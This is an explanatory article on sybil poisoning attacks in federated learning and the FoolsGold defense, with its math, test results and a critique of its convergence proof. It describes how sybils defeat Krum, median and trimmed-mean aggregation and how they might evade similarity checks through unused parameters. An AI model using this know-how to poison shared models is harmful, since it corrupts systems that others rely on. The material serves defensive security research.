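# Similarity-based sybil detection in federated learning

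## What is a sybil attack on federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing the data over. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or household sensor, trains the model on its own records and sends a server only the changes to the model, called updates. In a sybil attack, one party poses as several clients and uses their combined influence to steer the model. Similarity-based sybil detection is a defense that uses only the updates. The server compares them and reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar. The best-known version is FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018).

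### One round of training

The method got its name and its standard algorithm from a group at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of parameters $w_t$. Each of these clients takes a small batch of its own examples, works out which way to nudge the parameters so that the model makes fewer errors on them, nudges, and goes on to the next batch, usually for several passes through its data. It then sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server, which averages them:

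$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over all clients in the sum, so a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025), a recent survey, still ranks it as the most used aggregation rule. Since every client started from the same $w_t$, the server can get the same result by averaging the changes, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$, and adding the average to $w_t$. The change $\Delta_k$ is the client's update, and it is the only thing the server learns about client $k$.

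The FedAvg formula does not use clients' identities. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that clients could therefore send their updates through an anonymizing network such as Tor, which is good for privacy. But without identities, a server running plain FedAvg cannot tell ten clients from one client with ten accounts.

Later sections depend on how much the clients' data differ. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if all the examples are shuffled and dealt out to the clients at random. Each client then holds a small fair sample of the whole, and the model's error on that sample matches its overall error on average. Real clients' data are rarely IID. A phone holds what its owner types and photographs, and a children's hospital sees few cases of dementia. With non-IID data like these, the model's error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of its error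 on everyone's.

### What the attacker is after

Poisoning a model means corrupting its training. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform poorly overall. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify chosen inputs but keep working on everything else, so that nobody notices. Researchers measure the success of targeted poisoning by the attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs that the final model classifies as the attacker wants.

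Attackers commonly poison the shared model in one of two ways. In label flipping, the attacker trains on real examples of one class with the label of another, such as images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a wrong answer when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh's *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020) used a single white pixel in the bottom-right corner of an image to make the model classify any digit with that pixel as a 7. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) concentrated on "semantic" backdoors, which need no added pattern because they respond to features that already occur in unmodified inputs.

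In federated learning, the server can't inspect the training data for mislabelled digits, as an engineer could in ordinary machine learning, because it receives only vectors of parameter changes from clients. A flipped label reaches the server only through its effect on one of these vectors.

### Many names, one attacker

The word "sybil" comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers communicate directly with one another. These networks often keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single machine can lose or corrupt it. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), observed that this gives no protection if the machines are really one machine using several names. Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the term, taking it from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

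Douceur considered a network that makes every newcomer prove it has some computing power, for instance by solving a puzzle. A machine with ten times the power of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten participants. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same power for each test and pass as any number. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network meets. Federated learning does have a central server, which could in principle check identities, but Fung and colleagues assume that it doesn't or that the attacker gets past the check.

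The attack takes few resources. To compromise a thousand real phones, an attacker has to break into each one. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) points out that free Android emulators let an attacker impersonate many phones from one computer, with full control over each.

Sybils give an attacker more weight in the average. With $H$ honest clients, $S$ sybils and equal amounts of data, the sybils' share is $S/(S+H)$. Against ten honest clients, one sybil has 9% of the weight, five have a third and ten have half. The attacker can also lie about $n_k$, the dataset size each client declares. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack, and the server cannot check the declared sizes because the data are private. Fung and colleagues note that a client needn't even lie, since it can generate more examples or copy the ones it has.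 Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, try to address this by estimating each client's true data volume from the update it sends. A server could also ignore declared sizes and give every client equal weight, but the attacker could still increase its share by adding sybils.

One might ask why the attacker bothers with sybils at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious participant can make any weighted sum come out as it likes. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the vectors $V_i$ and the attacker wants the result to be $U$, it sends

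$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the honest contributions cancel. But this takes knowledge of what the others sent, and with a hundred equal clients the vector has to be something like a hundred times the normal length. A server can spot that by measuring lengths, which is why Fung and colleagues leave oversized updates out of their threat model. With sybils, each update can be of ordinary size.

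### Two sybils against ten honest clients

Fung and colleagues showed how few malicious clients an attack needs. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave each of ten honest clients all the training images of a different digit, which is about as non-IID as data can be. The clients trained a one-layer classifier for 3,000 rounds, each using 50 random examples per round. The researchers then added one or two malicious clients, each holding images of 1s labelled as 7s.

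| | No attack | 1 sybil | 2 sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the model takes for 7s (attack success rate) | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| 1s that the model gets right | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two sybils among twelve clients had only a sixth of the total weight, but their attack succeeded because only one honest client held any 1s. The sybils therefore outnumbered honest clients two to one in teaching the model what a 1 looks like. With one sybil, the two sides were equal, and the model stopped recognizing about a third of the 1s. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell by 1.4 points, so anyone watching only those digits would have noticed little.

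The setup favors the attacker. If five honest clients had held 1s, two sybils would not have outnumbered them. In their 2020 tests, Fung and colleagues found that the attack's success rises sharply once the sybils outnumber the honest clients that hold the targeted class. For a rare class, that may take very few sybils, however large the federation is.

Sybils need more combined weight to degrade the whole model. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, using about 546,000 real admissions spread unevenly over ten simulated hospitals. Sybils joined from round 10 on and all sent the same random vector. The paper reports AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With plain averaging, two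 sybils lowered the AUC from about 0.87 to 0.83, and five sybils, a third of the participants, lowered it to 0.57.

### Why the usual defenses fail

The standard defense against bad updates is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few outliers can shift the result. Much of this work is called "Byzantine", a computer science term for participants that may behave arbitrarily. Three aggregation rules come up often.

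Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one update and discards the others. The operator must specify $f$, the maximum number of attackers. For each of the $n$ updates, Krum adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors, then applies the update with the lowest sum to the model. It counts only near neighbors to guard against collusion. If it summed the distances to all updates, some attackers could shift the center by sending vectors far off to one side, and another could get its update selected by placing it at the new center. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so the attackers must be a minority. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which drops the $f$ updates with the highest sums and averages the rest. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

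Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyzed the other two rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both rules treat each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for a parameter. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the values, always less than half, from the top and the same fraction from the bottom, then averages the rest. Yin and colleagues proved that under both rules the attackers' influence stays bounded and grows in proportion to their share of the clients.

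These guarantees fail when sybils are the majority. If more than half the clients send the same value for a parameter, that value is the median. The trimmed mean removes less than half of the values from each end, so it can't remove a majority. Krum does worst. With fifteen identical sybils and ten honest clients, the largest $f$ that Krum permits is 11, so it compares each update with its 12 nearest neighbors. Every sybil has 14 exact copies, so its distances to those neighbors sum to zero, and no honest client can have a lower sum.

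Tertulino and colleagues measured this in the hospital test, setting each rule for the actual number of sybils as far as the rule allowed. All three rules withstood the attack when sybils were a third of the participants, but all three failed when sybils were half. The median produced a model that gave every patient the same score, and the other two rules produced models that did worse than guessing. The results were worse still when the sybils trained on real patient records with inverted labels. With sybils at one half, AUC was 0.19 for the median and the trimmed mean and 0.11 for Krum, so the models had largely learned to rank survivors above patients who died.

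Even a minority of sybils can defeat Krum when the honest clients' updates differ widely. Take an idealized version of the digit experiment, in which all updates have length 1, the ten honest ones are at right angles to each other, and the two sybils send one identical update at right angles to the rest. Any two different updates are then a squared distance of 2 apart. With $n=12$ and $f=2$, Krum sums over eight neighbors. An honest client scores $8 \times 2 = 16$. A sybil is at distance zero from the other sybil and scores $7 \times 2 = 14$, so Krum selects a sybil, and Multi-Krum removes two honest clients. The condition $2f+2<n$ easily holds here, but the proof also assumes that honest updates all come from one distribution, and these don't. Real updates are noisier, and Fung and colleagues put Multi-Krum's limit at 33% sybils, but they also saw it remove honest clients when honest updates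 varied a lot and sybil updates varied little.

Rules such as the trimmed mean need an honest majority, but a small minority can sometimes still do harm by carefully choosing the direction of its updates. In *MPAF* (2022), the fake clients have no data. They pick a random, useless model and push the shared model toward it in every round. On one dataset of purchases, adding 10% fake clients cut accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%.

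### Turning the rule around

All three rules trust updates that lie near many others and remove the influence of those that stand apart. This is sensible when attackers are few and honest clients have similar data. Sybils exploit it, because an attacker with many accounts can easily submit updates that agree with each other.

Similarity-based detection instead reduces a client's weight when its updates are too similar to another client's. Honest clients with different data should send different updates, while sybils with a common goal should keep pushing the model in a similar direction. FoolsGold measures this similarity by comparing the directions of the clients' accumulated updates. The operator does not have to guess the number of attackers, and adding sybils doesn't help the attacker by sheer number, since each one is another client with similar updates. This approach depends on the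 sybils being more alike than the honest clients, so it can't detect a lone attacker, because no other client sends similar updates.

Whether sybils are alike depends on how the attacker runs them. In a 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues classified sybils first by where their updates come from. Clones all train on the same dataset, act-alikes each train on a different one, and clowns do not train at all. The attacker instead generates the clowns' updates with an algorithm, as in MPAF. Most attacks known at the time used clowns.

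Sybil attacks also differ in how closely the sybils coordinate. Uncoordinated sybils act independently and rely on brute force. Sybils in a swarm share information occasionally. Puppets synchronize in every round, so the attacker can split a calculation among them or choose each update based on the others. When Fung and colleagues surveyed the literature, most attacks were uncoordinated, and all the synchronized ones aimed at untargeted poisoning.

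Finally, sybils differ in churn. Remainers join and stay, while churners leave and come back, perhaps under new names, so that the server cannot connect their past and present behavior. Fung and colleagues found no published attack on federated learning that used churners.

FoolsGold is designed for one of these combinations, clones that stay in the system and carry out targeted poisoning. Similarity should be clearest in this case because clones train on the same examples, so their updates push the model in the same direction. The longer they stay, the more history the server can compare. By contrast, act-alikes train on different examples, clowns can send any vector the attacker chooses, and churners that rejoin under a new name have no history.

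## How does FoolsGold turn similarity into a penalty?

In every round, FoolsGold multiplies each client's update by a weight between 0 and 1. A client whose updates have not resembled any other client's has a weight at or near 1. If two clients have sent nearly identical updates all along, both their weights drop to 0. FoolsGold doesn't require any changes to the clients' software.

### Two premises

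FoolsGold assumes both that sybils with a common goal send similar updates and that honest clients with different data don't.

If an attacker really trains, the claim about sybils follows from how training works. At each step, a client calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters so that the error on the current batch of examples falls fastest. Sybils whose data are all 1s labelled as 7s need the same changes, which raise the score for 7 and lower the score for 1 when an image looks like a 1. But an attacker doesn't have to train, and for clowns, the sybils that make up their vectors, the claim is only an assumption about what a successful attack requires.

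In the hospital test, Tertulino and colleagues tried FoolsGold on both kinds of attacker. The sybils that all sent the same random vector had identical update histories, and FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack, even when they made up 60% of the participants. They were easy to catch, since a simple search for duplicates would also have found them. The label-flipping sybils are better evidence because they trained as the hospitals did, but on 5,000 real records with inverted labels. FoolsGold held them to less than 4% of the total weight in every round, even when they were half of the participants.

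The claim that honest clients send dissimilar updates is shakier. The digit experiment satisfies it by design, because each client trains the model on a different digit. But Tertulino and colleagues found that updates from ten hospitals resembled each other because they shared a clinical signal. All ten hospitals predicted the same outcome from the same seven variables. Even so, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 against identical sybils, nearly the same as the 0.889 it reached with no attack.

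FoolsGold could do this because its later steps compare clients with one another, not with a fixed standard. Honest clients can be similar as long as the sybils are clearly more similar. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) states the assumption in these relative terms. If the honest clients are more similar than the sybils, FoolsGold penalizes the honest clients instead, as it did the hospitals once the sybils added enough random noise.

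In their 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues say that the second premise is clearest with non-IID data but that FoolsGold does not rely on such data. Their slides for the paper, however, list a non-IID setting among the assumptions.

### Comparing directions

FoolsGold measures likeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

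The dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies the two vectors parameter by parameter and adds up the results, and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

FoolsGold uses cosine similarity rather than the ordinary distance between two updates, which Krum uses. Sybils could easily defeat a distance measure by scaling their updates. Suppose one sybil sends $u$ and another sends $3u$. Both push the model in the same direction, but the distance between them is twice the length of $u$. Two honest updates of the same length as $u$, at a right angle to each other, are only about 1.41 times that length apart, so by distance the honest pair would look more alike than the sybils. The cosine similarity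 is 1 for the sybils and 0 for the honest pair.

Honest updates also vary in length for reasons unrelated to the data. Fung and colleagues mention the local learning rate, which sets how much a client changes its model at each training step. The server does not control this rate.

A sybil can also change the direction of its update. In 2018, Fung and colleagues wrote that an attacker could not do this without making the attack less effective. In their 2020 version, they say only that the direction indicates an update's purpose. The earlier claim was too strong, because a model can have parameters that don't affect its answers, and an attacker can set those to anything.

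*FedSECA* (2025) gives some independent support for looking beyond an update's length. It reports that two well-known attacks, Fang and ALIE, can produce malicious updates that are about as long as honest ones but not well aligned with them. It also reports that cosine similarity doesn't consistently separate malicious from honest updates across attacks. FoolsGold uses similarity slightly differently, because it compares every client with every other client and has no sample of known honest updates to compare them against.

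### Adding up the rounds

A single update is a noisy sign of what a client is trying to do, because clients train on small random batches. Two sybils with the same thousand mislabelled images may each draw a different fifty, so their updates differ by chance. If they calculated gradients on all their data at once, their updates would be identical and would expose them immediately. Smaller batches make the differences larger, and a sybil can choose its own batch size.

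FoolsGold therefore compares update histories. The history of client $i$ is the sum of everything it has sent over $T$ rounds:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose two sybils each send $g + e$ in every round. The signal $g$ is the same for both, and the noise $e$ has mean zero and is drawn independently for each sybil and round. Let $S$ be the squared length of the signal and $N$ the expected squared length of the noise. After $T$ rounds, each sybil's history is the sum of $T$ copies of the signal and $T$ independent noise terms.

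In the dot product of the two histories, the noise terms cancel on average and $T^2 S$ remains. The squared length of each history is about $T^2 S + TN$, because independent pieces of noise partly cancel and their squared length grows only in proportion to $T$. The expected cosine is therefore roughly

$$\frac{T^2 S}{T^2 S + TN} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{N}{TS}}$$

With noise nine times as strong as the signal ($N/S = 9$), the cosine between two sybils is 0.10 after one round, 0.53 after ten and 0.92 after a hundred. The approximation works well when there are many parameters. The one-layer digit classifier has 7,840, and if the noise spreads evenly over them, random variation changes the cosine by only about 0.01.

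The same averaging exposes whatever honest clients have in common. Split an honest client's signal into a part that it shares with another client, of squared length $C$, and a part that comes from its own data, of squared length $P$. If the private parts are at right angles to each other, the expected cosine between the two histories is about

$$\frac{C}{C + P + N/T}$$

Adding rounds shrinks the noise term but does not change $C$ or $P$, so the cosine rises towards $C/(C+P)$ instead of 1. The table compares two sybils with two honest clients with $C = P$, again with noise nine times the total signal.

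| Rounds | Two sybils | Two honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The two columns differ because of $P$. If the honest clients' data are IID, $P$ is zero and their formula becomes the one for sybils, so a longer history makes honest clients look just as suspicious as sybils.

Honest clients fare better in real training than they would if their shared signal stayed constant. As the shared model comes to fit their data, their updates increasingly cancel each other out, which is why the model stops changing, and the part they have in common fades. The sybils' signal doesn't fade as long as the defense holds, because a model that still classifies 1s as 1s gives them the same large error in round 1,000 as in round 100. Fung and colleagues plotted the histories of ten honest clients with IID face images and five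 sybils. Random batches had made the honest clients' histories visibly different from one another, and the sybils still stood out by their common pattern in the parameters for the classes they attacked.

Theory also supports the use of memory. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) studied attackers who repeatedly add disturbances that are small enough to hide in the honest clients' noise but add up over many rounds. They proved that such attackers can keep a model away from the best solution forever if the server doesn't track which client sent what in earlier rounds. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum don't track this, so they are all vulnerable.

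Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum. Averaging over the last hundred gradients or so cuts the variance of an honest client's noise to about a hundredth, while a repeated disturbance keeps its full size. They then apply a robust rule that assumes an honest majority, so they look for outliers, whereas FoolsGold looks for near-copies. Their average also discounts old rounds, while FoolsGold uses a plain sum in which a client's first update keeps its full weight for as long as the client stays.

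Both methods need clients to keep the same identities from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of clients can be malicious in each round, their impossibility result covers every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, but a sybil attacker is assumed to have already got around that check.

### Choosing which parameters to compare

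Before comparing histories, FoolsGold can weight some of the model's parameters more heavily than others. In the one-layer digit classifier, each parameter multiplies the brightness of one pixel. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black (zero) in nearly every image, so the parameters attached to them can take any value without affecting the model's answers. An attacker could fill these parameters with a different pattern for each sybil, which would make the sybils look unrelated without weakening the attack.

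Fung and colleagues therefore estimate how much each parameter matters from its size in the output layer of the current shared model. The output layer is the last one, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each class, so a large parameter there has a large influence on the predicted probabilities. They normalize the sizes across classes so that no class dominates the comparison. With importance $q_p$ for parameter $p$, a standard form of weighted cosine is

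$$cs_{ij} = \frac{\sum_p q_p H_{i,p} H_{j,p}}{\sqrt{\sum_p q_p H_{i,p}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_p q_p H_{j,p}^2}}$$

A hard filter sets $q_p$ to 1 for the most important parameters and to 0 for the rest. A soft filter makes $q_p$ proportional to the parameter's size. Filtering is optional, and Tertulino and colleagues left it out of their version.

The reasoning behind the filter overlooks parameters that the attack needs but the model doesn't. Fung and colleagues consider only parameters that the model needs, whether or not the attack has to change them, and parameters that neither needs. Yet their own single-pixel backdoor depends on the weight on the bottom-right pixel, which is useless for reading digits. While the attack is failing, that weight tends to stay small, so the filter will largely ignore it even though the sybils agree there. All the sybils' images carry the label 7, so the sybils also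 resemble each other elsewhere and may still be caught.

In networks with many layers, FoolsGold compares clients only on the output layer. With SqueezeNet, a compact image model, Fung and colleagues compared clients on about 5,000 of the 727,000 parameters. Parameters in earlier layers do not translate directly into the probability of a class, and the researchers left how to judge them to future work. CosDefense, a detector that Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) presented in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, also uses only the last layer, but it compares each client with the shared model instead of with the other clients.

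### From similarities to weights

The server now has a similarity $cs_{ij}$ for every pair of clients, a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of clients. For each client it takes the highest:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

FoolsGold uses a client's highest similarity to any other client as that client's suspicion score, so one near-copy is enough to raise it. An average would work poorly because two sybils among a hundred honest clients would each have one close match and a hundred distant ones, which would keep their averages low.

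The maximum has a cost for honest clients. An honest client that happens to resemble one sybil gets a high score too, and Fung and colleagues expected this above all for the client that holds the class under attack. The next step, pardoning, is for such clients. The server goes through every ordered pair, and wherever the other client is the more suspicious one ($v_j > v_i$), it lowers client $i$'s similarity to it:

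$$cs_{ij} \leftarrow cs_{ij} \cdot \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

The change lowers $cs_{ij}$ but leaves $cs_{ji}$ the same. The two most similar clients always have equal scores, so neither is pardoned for its similarity to the other. If those two are honest clients with nearly the same data, pardoning doesn't help them. It would even help sybils that were less similar to each other than the honest clients were.

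The formula also assumes positive similarities. When $v_i$ is negative and $v_j$ is positive, the multiplication turns a negative similarity into a positive one. This does little harm if $v_j$ is large, but an implementation could avoid it by setting negative values to zero first.

After pardoning, the server turns similarity into a provisional weight by subtracting each client's highest remaining similarity from 1:

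$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

It then divides all the provisional weights by the largest:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{\max_k \alpha_k}$$

Fung and colleagues justify this division by assuming that at least one client is honest and so deserves full weight. The division also makes each client's weight relative to the others'. Suppose ten honest clients have IID data and their highest similarities all lie between 0.90 and 0.92. Their provisional weights are only 0.08 to 0.10, but after the division they lie between 0.8 and 1, and no client is penalized. This protection would fail if one client were very different from the rest, because it would raise the largest provisional weight and so lower the others' weights after the division.

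If FoolsGold stopped here, sybils would keep a little weight, and an attacker could make up for that with numbers. With a weight of 0.058 each, eighteen sybils together outweigh one honest client at full weight. The last step therefore pushes low values down to 0 and high values up to 1. It uses the logit, the natural logarithm of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$, falls without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and rises without limit as it approaches 1:

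$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The operator chooses $\kappa$, which Fung and colleagues call the confidence parameter and set to 1 in their experiments.

With that setting it is easy to find where the cut-offs lie. The weight reaches 0 when the logarithm equals -0.5, and solving $\alpha/(1-\alpha) = e^{-0.5}$ gives

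$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.378$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the weight reaches 1 when the logarithm equals 0.5, which gives $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.622$. Rescaled values below 0.378 become 0, values above 0.622 become 1, and only values in the narrow range between them get a partial weight. Changing $\kappa$ moves the upper cut-off, to 0.5 for $\kappa = 2$ and to 0.82 for $\kappa = 0.5$. The lower cut-off stays at 0.378 because the expression in brackets is zero there, so multiplying it by $\kappa$ has no effect.

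Because of these cut-offs, the defense may take time to start working. If the sybils in the table of rounds do not resemble the honest clients, the sybils' provisional weight after ten rounds is 0.47 and the honest clients' is 0.74. Rescaling raises the sybils' value to 0.64, which is still high enough for full weight. They begin to lose weight at round 11 and reach 0 at round 30. With less noise, the delay would be shorter.

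Finally, the server applies the updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_{i,t}$$

FoolsGold does not use the declared dataset sizes $n_k$ from federated averaging, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating its own. The weights act as a separate learning rate for each client and need not add up to 1. With more clients at full weight, the model takes a larger total step unless the operator divides by the sum of the weights.

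The server does not expel a client whose weight is 0. It keeps adding the client's updates to its history and recalculates all the weights in the next round.

### An example with five clients

This example has two sybils, S1 and S2, and three honest clients, H1, H2 and H3. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. The sybils' update histories are nearly identical, and the honest clients' histories are slightly similar to each other. H1's history also somewhat resembles the sybils', perhaps because H1 holds the class they attack. The cosine similarities between the histories are as follows.

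| | S1 | S2 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | – | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| S2 | 0.95 | – | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| H1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| H2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – | 0.20 |
| H3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |

Each client's $v$ is the highest number in its row. H1's $v$ is 0.40, its similarity to the sybils. The sybils have a $v$ of 0.95, so pardoning lowers H1's similarity to each of them to $0.40 \times 0.40/0.95 = 0.17$. H2 is less suspicious than H1, with a $v$ of 0.30, so their similarity of 0.30 is unchanged in H1's row and becomes H1's new maximum. In H2's row, pardoning lowers the same similarity to $0.30 \times 0.30/0.40 = 0.225$, because H1 has the higher $v$. The sybils all have the same $v$, so their similarity to each other stays at 0.95.

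| Client | $v$ | Maximum after pardoning | 1 minus maximum | Rescaled | Logit plus 0.5 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.058 | -2.29 | 0 |
| S2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.058 | -2.29 | 0 |
| H1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.808 | 1.94 | 1 |
| H2 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.894 | 2.63 | 1 |
| H3 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.867 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The server divides every provisional weight by the largest, H3's 0.867, so H3's becomes exactly 1. The logit of 1 is infinite, and clipping reduces it to a weight of 1. The three honest clients end up with full weight and the sybils with none. If the server averaged each row instead of taking its maximum, it would get 0.375 for a sybil and 0.30 for H1, hardly enough of a difference to act on.

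Pardoning raised H1's provisional weight from 0.60 to 0.70, but H1 would have kept full weight without it. Pardoning would make a difference if H1's similarity to each sybil were 0.70 instead of 0.40, with everything else unchanged. Without pardoning, H1's provisional weight would then be 0.30. The largest would be H3's 0.80, so H1's rescaled value would be 0.375, just below the cut-off. H1 would lose all its influence, and the model might lose its only honest source of data on the class under attack.

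With pardoning, H1's similarity to the sybils falls to $0.70 \times 0.70/0.95 = 0.52$. This gives H1 a provisional weight of 0.48, a rescaled value of 0.56 and a final weight of 0.74. So pardoning can save a client from exclusion, but it doesn't always restore full weight. Pardoning reduces the similarity less as H1's score approaches the sybils' score, because the ratio of the two scores approaches 1.

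### What the convergence proof covers

Penalizing clients changes how the model trains, which could keep it from becoming a good model. In an appendix, Fung and colleagues present a theorem that training under FoolsGold converges at a rate of $O(1/T^2)$, meaning that after $T$ rounds the remaining error is at most a constant divided by $T^2$.

The proof borrows its convergence rate from a known analysis of ordinary training with random batches. According to the paper, that analysis carries over if every sybil's weight goes to 0 and every honest client's weight goes to 1, because the model then trains as if only the honest clients were there. Most of the proof shows when the weights behave this way.

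The proof assumes that all sybils have the same goal, and so the same ideal gradient, which Fung and colleagues define as the vector from the starting model to the model that would best fit a client's data. The sybils' histories approach this common vector, apart from an error caused by the honest clients' contributions, and so become more similar. Once the similarity passes a threshold, the logit sets their weight to 0. (The appendix has the similarity staying "below" the threshold, but this must be a mistake for "above", since FoolsGold penalizes high similarity.) The theorem does not cover an attacker who gives each sybil a different goal or adds a lasting difference to each one's updates.

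The proof also assumes that no two honest clients have ideal gradients with a cosine similarity above a second threshold. With $\kappa = 1$, the thresholds are 0.622 for sybils and 0.378 for honest clients. These are the logit cut-offs expressed as similarities.

Two details of the thresholds do not match the algorithm. The appendix gives them as functions of $\kappa$:

$$\beta_m \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-0.5\kappa}}{1+e^{-0.5\kappa}}, \qquad \beta_g \le 1 - \frac{e^{0.5\kappa}}{1+e^{0.5\kappa}}$$

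In the appendix's formulas, $\beta_m$ is the similarity at which a malicious client's weight reaches 0, and $\beta_g$ is the highest similarity at which an honest client keeps full weight. The algorithm multiplies the whole bracket by $\kappa$, but the formulas are correct only for a version that divides the logarithm by $\kappa$. The two versions agree only at $\kappa = 1$. For $\kappa = 2$, the appendix puts $\beta_g$ at 0.27, but in the algorithm it is 0.5 before rescaling. Anyone setting $\kappa$ from the expected similarity of clients' data should therefore use the algorithm.

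The thresholds also don't account for rescaling. In the five-client example, dividing by 0.867 raises the similarity at which a client's weight reaches zero from 0.62 to 0.67, and the limit for full weight from 0.38 to 0.46. Rescaling usually lets both honest clients and sybils be more similar before they lose weight. This explains how FoolsGold could work for the hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' test. Those hospitals were more alike than noisy sybils with an expected cosine of 0.5, which is well above the 0.378 that the theorem allows. They still kept their influence when the sybils were identical.

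The appendix's $1/T^2$ rate is doubtful for training on random batches. Karimireddy and colleagues give the best possible rate for the general problem, even without attackers, as $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in each client's gradients, $n$ is the number of clients and $T$ is the number of rounds. The comparison is loose because they measure error by the squared length of the gradient and their result covers models with many layers. But cutting the error to a hundredth takes ten times as many rounds at a rate of $1/T^2$, and ten thousand times as many at $1/\sqrt{T}$.

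## How well did it stop sybils in its authors' tests?

FoolsGold's convergence theorem covers sybils that share one goal, and Fung and colleagues mostly tested it on such sybils. Groups of five or more almost never succeeded, even when they outnumbered the honest clients 99 to 1, but a lone attacker did much better. The first results, published in August 2018, covered three datasets. By the time Fung and colleagues presented the work at a security conference in October 2020, they had added a fourth dataset, a backdoor attack and more defenses for comparison.

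### The setup

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Honest clients | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 | One layer |
| VGGFace2 | Faces of ten people | 7,380 | 10 | SqueezeNet or VGGNet |
| KDDCup99 | Types of network traffic | 494,020 | 23 | One layer |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 50 | One layer |

The basic setup had one honest client per class, which held all of that class's training examples. Training ran for 3,000 rounds on the digits and the network traffic, 500 on the faces and 100 on the reviews. Each result is an average over five runs. In most tests the clients sent an update after every training step. Fung and colleagues also tried federated averaging and found a negligible difference.

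Fung and colleagues switched off two parts of the algorithm, the update history and the filter for important parameters, except when testing those parts. In most of these runs, the server therefore compared clients on their updates from a single round.

One round was probably enough because the sybils' data were so uniform. Each sybil in the digit test drew 50 images per round, all 1s labelled as 7s. An update averaged over 50 such images changes little from one draw to the next, so two sybils' updates have a high cosine similarity from the start. The main results therefore support comparing directions and the steps that turn similarity into weights, but provide little evidence for using the update history.

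### One attacker, five and 990

Fung and colleagues gave exact figures for two of the datasets in their 2020 talk.

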